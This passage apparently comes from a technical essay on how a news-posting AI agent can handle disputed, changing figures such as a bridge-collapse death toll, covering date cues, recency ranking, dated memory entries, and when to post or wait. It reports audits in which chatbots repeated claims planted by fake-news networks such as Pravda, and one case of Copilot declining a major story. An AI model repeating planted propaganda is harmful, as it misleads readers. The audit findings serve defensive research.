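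Planted numbers are particularly relevant to a death toll. When ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, its answer included a note that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. When NewsGuard asked a similar question in Mandarin, Copilot repeated a false claim from AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites, that there were 8 million signatures.

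In audits like these, "failed to debunk" can include declining to answer as well as repeating the false claim. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, report that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk 53% of pro-China false claims, against 24% for Western ones. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. For an agent that can choose not to post, declining is much less harmful than repeating the claim.

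### Dated queries

An agent can easily include the date in a query, and Pathirage and Srijomkwan's results suggest that a time cue makes some models more likely to search and answer correctly. But the agent should leave the disputed number out, because a search for "seven dead bridge collapse" favours pages that contain "seven", whether or not that count is current.

A date in the prompt does less than one might hope. To isolate its effect, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which an official source established when some guidance stopped applying. They showed the model the same old document, question and answer options twice, changing only the date on which it was supposedly answering. They then calculated

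$$G = R_{\text{valid}} - R_{\text{expired}}$$

Here *R*<sub>valid</sub> is how often the model gave the old answer while the guidance still applied, and *R*<sub>expired</sub> is how often it did so after the guidance expired. A model that used the date perfectly would score 1, and one that ignored it would score 0.

With dates alone, *G* was small for all four models. When the prompt also gave the date on which the guidance stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less. Large models can evidently apply an end date when given one, but they rarely infer from a document's age that it has expired.

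That failing is understandable, because an article's age alone doesn't show whether it is outdated. A death toll reported ten hours ago may already be wrong, but a ten-year-old article can still be right about when a bridge opened.

### What favouring the newest page costs

A search engine can also rank newer pages higher. In one test, Ahmed and colleagues ranked one current and two outdated documents per question by relevance and recency. When the dates were accurate, this lowered the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

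Ouyang and colleagues' search engine discounted old pages with a Gaussian curve. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = m \, e^{-a^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where *m* is how well the page matches the query, *a* is its age, and *σ* sets how quickly old pages lose value. Suppose the bridge agent searches at 19:00 with *σ* set to 4 hours:

| Page | Toll given | Match | Age | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning article, 09:00 | 4 | 0.92 | 10 h | 0.04 |
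| Noon article, 12:00 | 7 | 0.90 | 7 h | 0.19 |
| Official statement, 18:40 | 6 | 0.70 | 20 min | 0.70 |
| Rewrite of the noon article, 18:55 | 7 | 0.88 | 5 min | 0.88 |

The official statement ranks last when results are ordered only by how well they match the query. The discount for age moves it above both early articles, but a website's 18:55 rewrite of the noon article ranks first. The rewrite is newer than the statement but repeats an outdated count that is almost seven hours old.

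Favouring new pages also rewards anyone who publishes constantly. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles average nearly 10,000 a day, so one of its pages could often be the newest on a subject. It would be safer for the agent to collect recent pages, find out who made each count and when, and rank the counts. The rewrite would then be timed at 12:00 and rank below the official statement.

### Recording when a fact stopped holding

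If models use end dates well, the agent's memory should store them. Zep, the memory system described earlier as a network of dated links, records when a fact began and ceased to hold, as well as when the system learned of it. If a new fact contradicts an old one, Zep closes the old entry and keeps it as history. Entry *i* then applies at time *t* if

$$b_i \le t < e_i$$

where *b<sub>i</sub>* is when the fact began to hold and *e<sub>i</sub>* is when it ceased to.

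This works well for a change such as a new chancellor. Scholz really was chancellor until Merz took over. A corrected death toll is different, because if 6 people died, it was never true that 7 had. The agent should therefore store what people reported:

| Stored fact | Began to hold | Ceased to hold | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest reported toll is 4 (police) | 09:00 | 12:00 | 13:12 |
| The latest reported toll is 7 (rescue worker) | 12:00 | 18:40 | 13:14 |
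| The latest reported toll is 6 (officials) | 18:40 | | 18:45 |

The last column can't replace the others. If the agent didn't read the rescue worker's interview until 19:00, a system that treated the most recently saved fact as the most current would replace 6 with 7.

End dates help only if the system notices that something has changed, and Zep missed about half of all changes in the HaluMem results given earlier. When a change is missed, the old entry has no end date to show that it is outdated. The empty field may even make a false number look current, so the bridge agent should also record when it last checked.

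### Reporting the disagreement, or waiting

When a death toll is still unsettled, ranking the retrieved reports can't identify the correct number because nobody knows it yet. The agent could attribute each figure to its source and write, "At 13:15, police had confirmed 4 deaths. A rescue worker estimated 7." Both sentences would still be true if officials later settled on 6, although readers would need an update.

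Reporting a disagreement is only fair if both sides have some credibility. In the April 2025 audit, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites without endorsing their claims presented those claims as part of a set of "conflicting reports", which treats planted stories as rival accounts. Before reporting a conflict, the agent should discard sites that have no identifiable publisher and no independent confirmation. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) gives the model a description of each publisher next to its evidence and tells it to consider the publisher's credibility and bias. This only works if someone has already described the site, which is unlikely for a very new one.

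Chatbots could avoid repeating unreliable reports by waiting for better ones, but they now rarely decline to answer. In the EBU study, assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU also cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined 31% of its test questions in August 2024 but none a year later, as more of them began to search the web. NewsGuard thinks this is one reason they repeated more falsehoods.

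Refusing to answer also causes problems. Copilot declined to discuss one of the biggest news stories in Norway, about a doctor accused of abusing patients. If the bridge agent stays silent all afternoon, the false posts go unanswered during the hours when most people read them.

The choice depends on how the agent values the possible results. Let *p* be the probability that a figure is right, *b* the benefit of a correct post and *c* the harm of a wrong one. If waiting counts as zero, posting is better when

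$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If a wrong death toll does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should post a toll only when the probability that it is correct is above 75%. The agent must estimate that probability from how often similar early counts proved correct, because a model's own confidence may only reflect how many copies of one report it has read. None of these studies measured how long a news agent should wait.

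### Outcome labels that expire

Like the news archive, the experience store can become outdated. Suppose a bridge collapses on a Monday. That evening the agent posts "Officials put the death toll at 6", and a reviewer marks the post as correct. On Wednesday one of the injured dies in hospital, and officials raise the count to 7. The post is still labelled "correct", so a later search of the store would return it as an example of an accurate death toll.

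Changing the label to "wrong" would also mislead the agent, because it did everything right on Monday. If a second post from Monday evening had copied 7 from an unsourced blog, it would have been wrong at the time, but a review on Wednesday that only compared numbers would mark it as correct. The agent would then learn to prefer the blog to the officials.

It would be better to keep two verdicts, one on the number and one on the method:

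| Post from Monday evening | Number, Monday | Number, Wednesday | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Officials put the death toll at 6" | Right | Out of date | Good |
| "Seven people died", from a blog | Wrong | Matches the new count | Bad |

A label on a news post should therefore include the verdict, the evidence behind it, the time of the check and the time of the next check. TrustTrade already fills in the results of a trade at fixed intervals. A news agent would also have to recheck results it has already filled in, perhaps after a day, a week and a month, and whenever officials publish a new count. A curator like the one Suresh and colleagues tested could do this by reopening the official page.

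Reviews can change which records the agent uses. In the earlier example, the motorway record ranked first, with 7 successes in 8 tasks, an estimated success rate of 0.80 and a score of 0.68. If reviews found that three of those successes came from a poor method that matched the count by chance, the rate would fall to (4 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.50 and the score to 0.425. The flood record, at 0.45, would then rank first. Before reusing either record, the agent should check when somebody last reviewed the labels behind its score.
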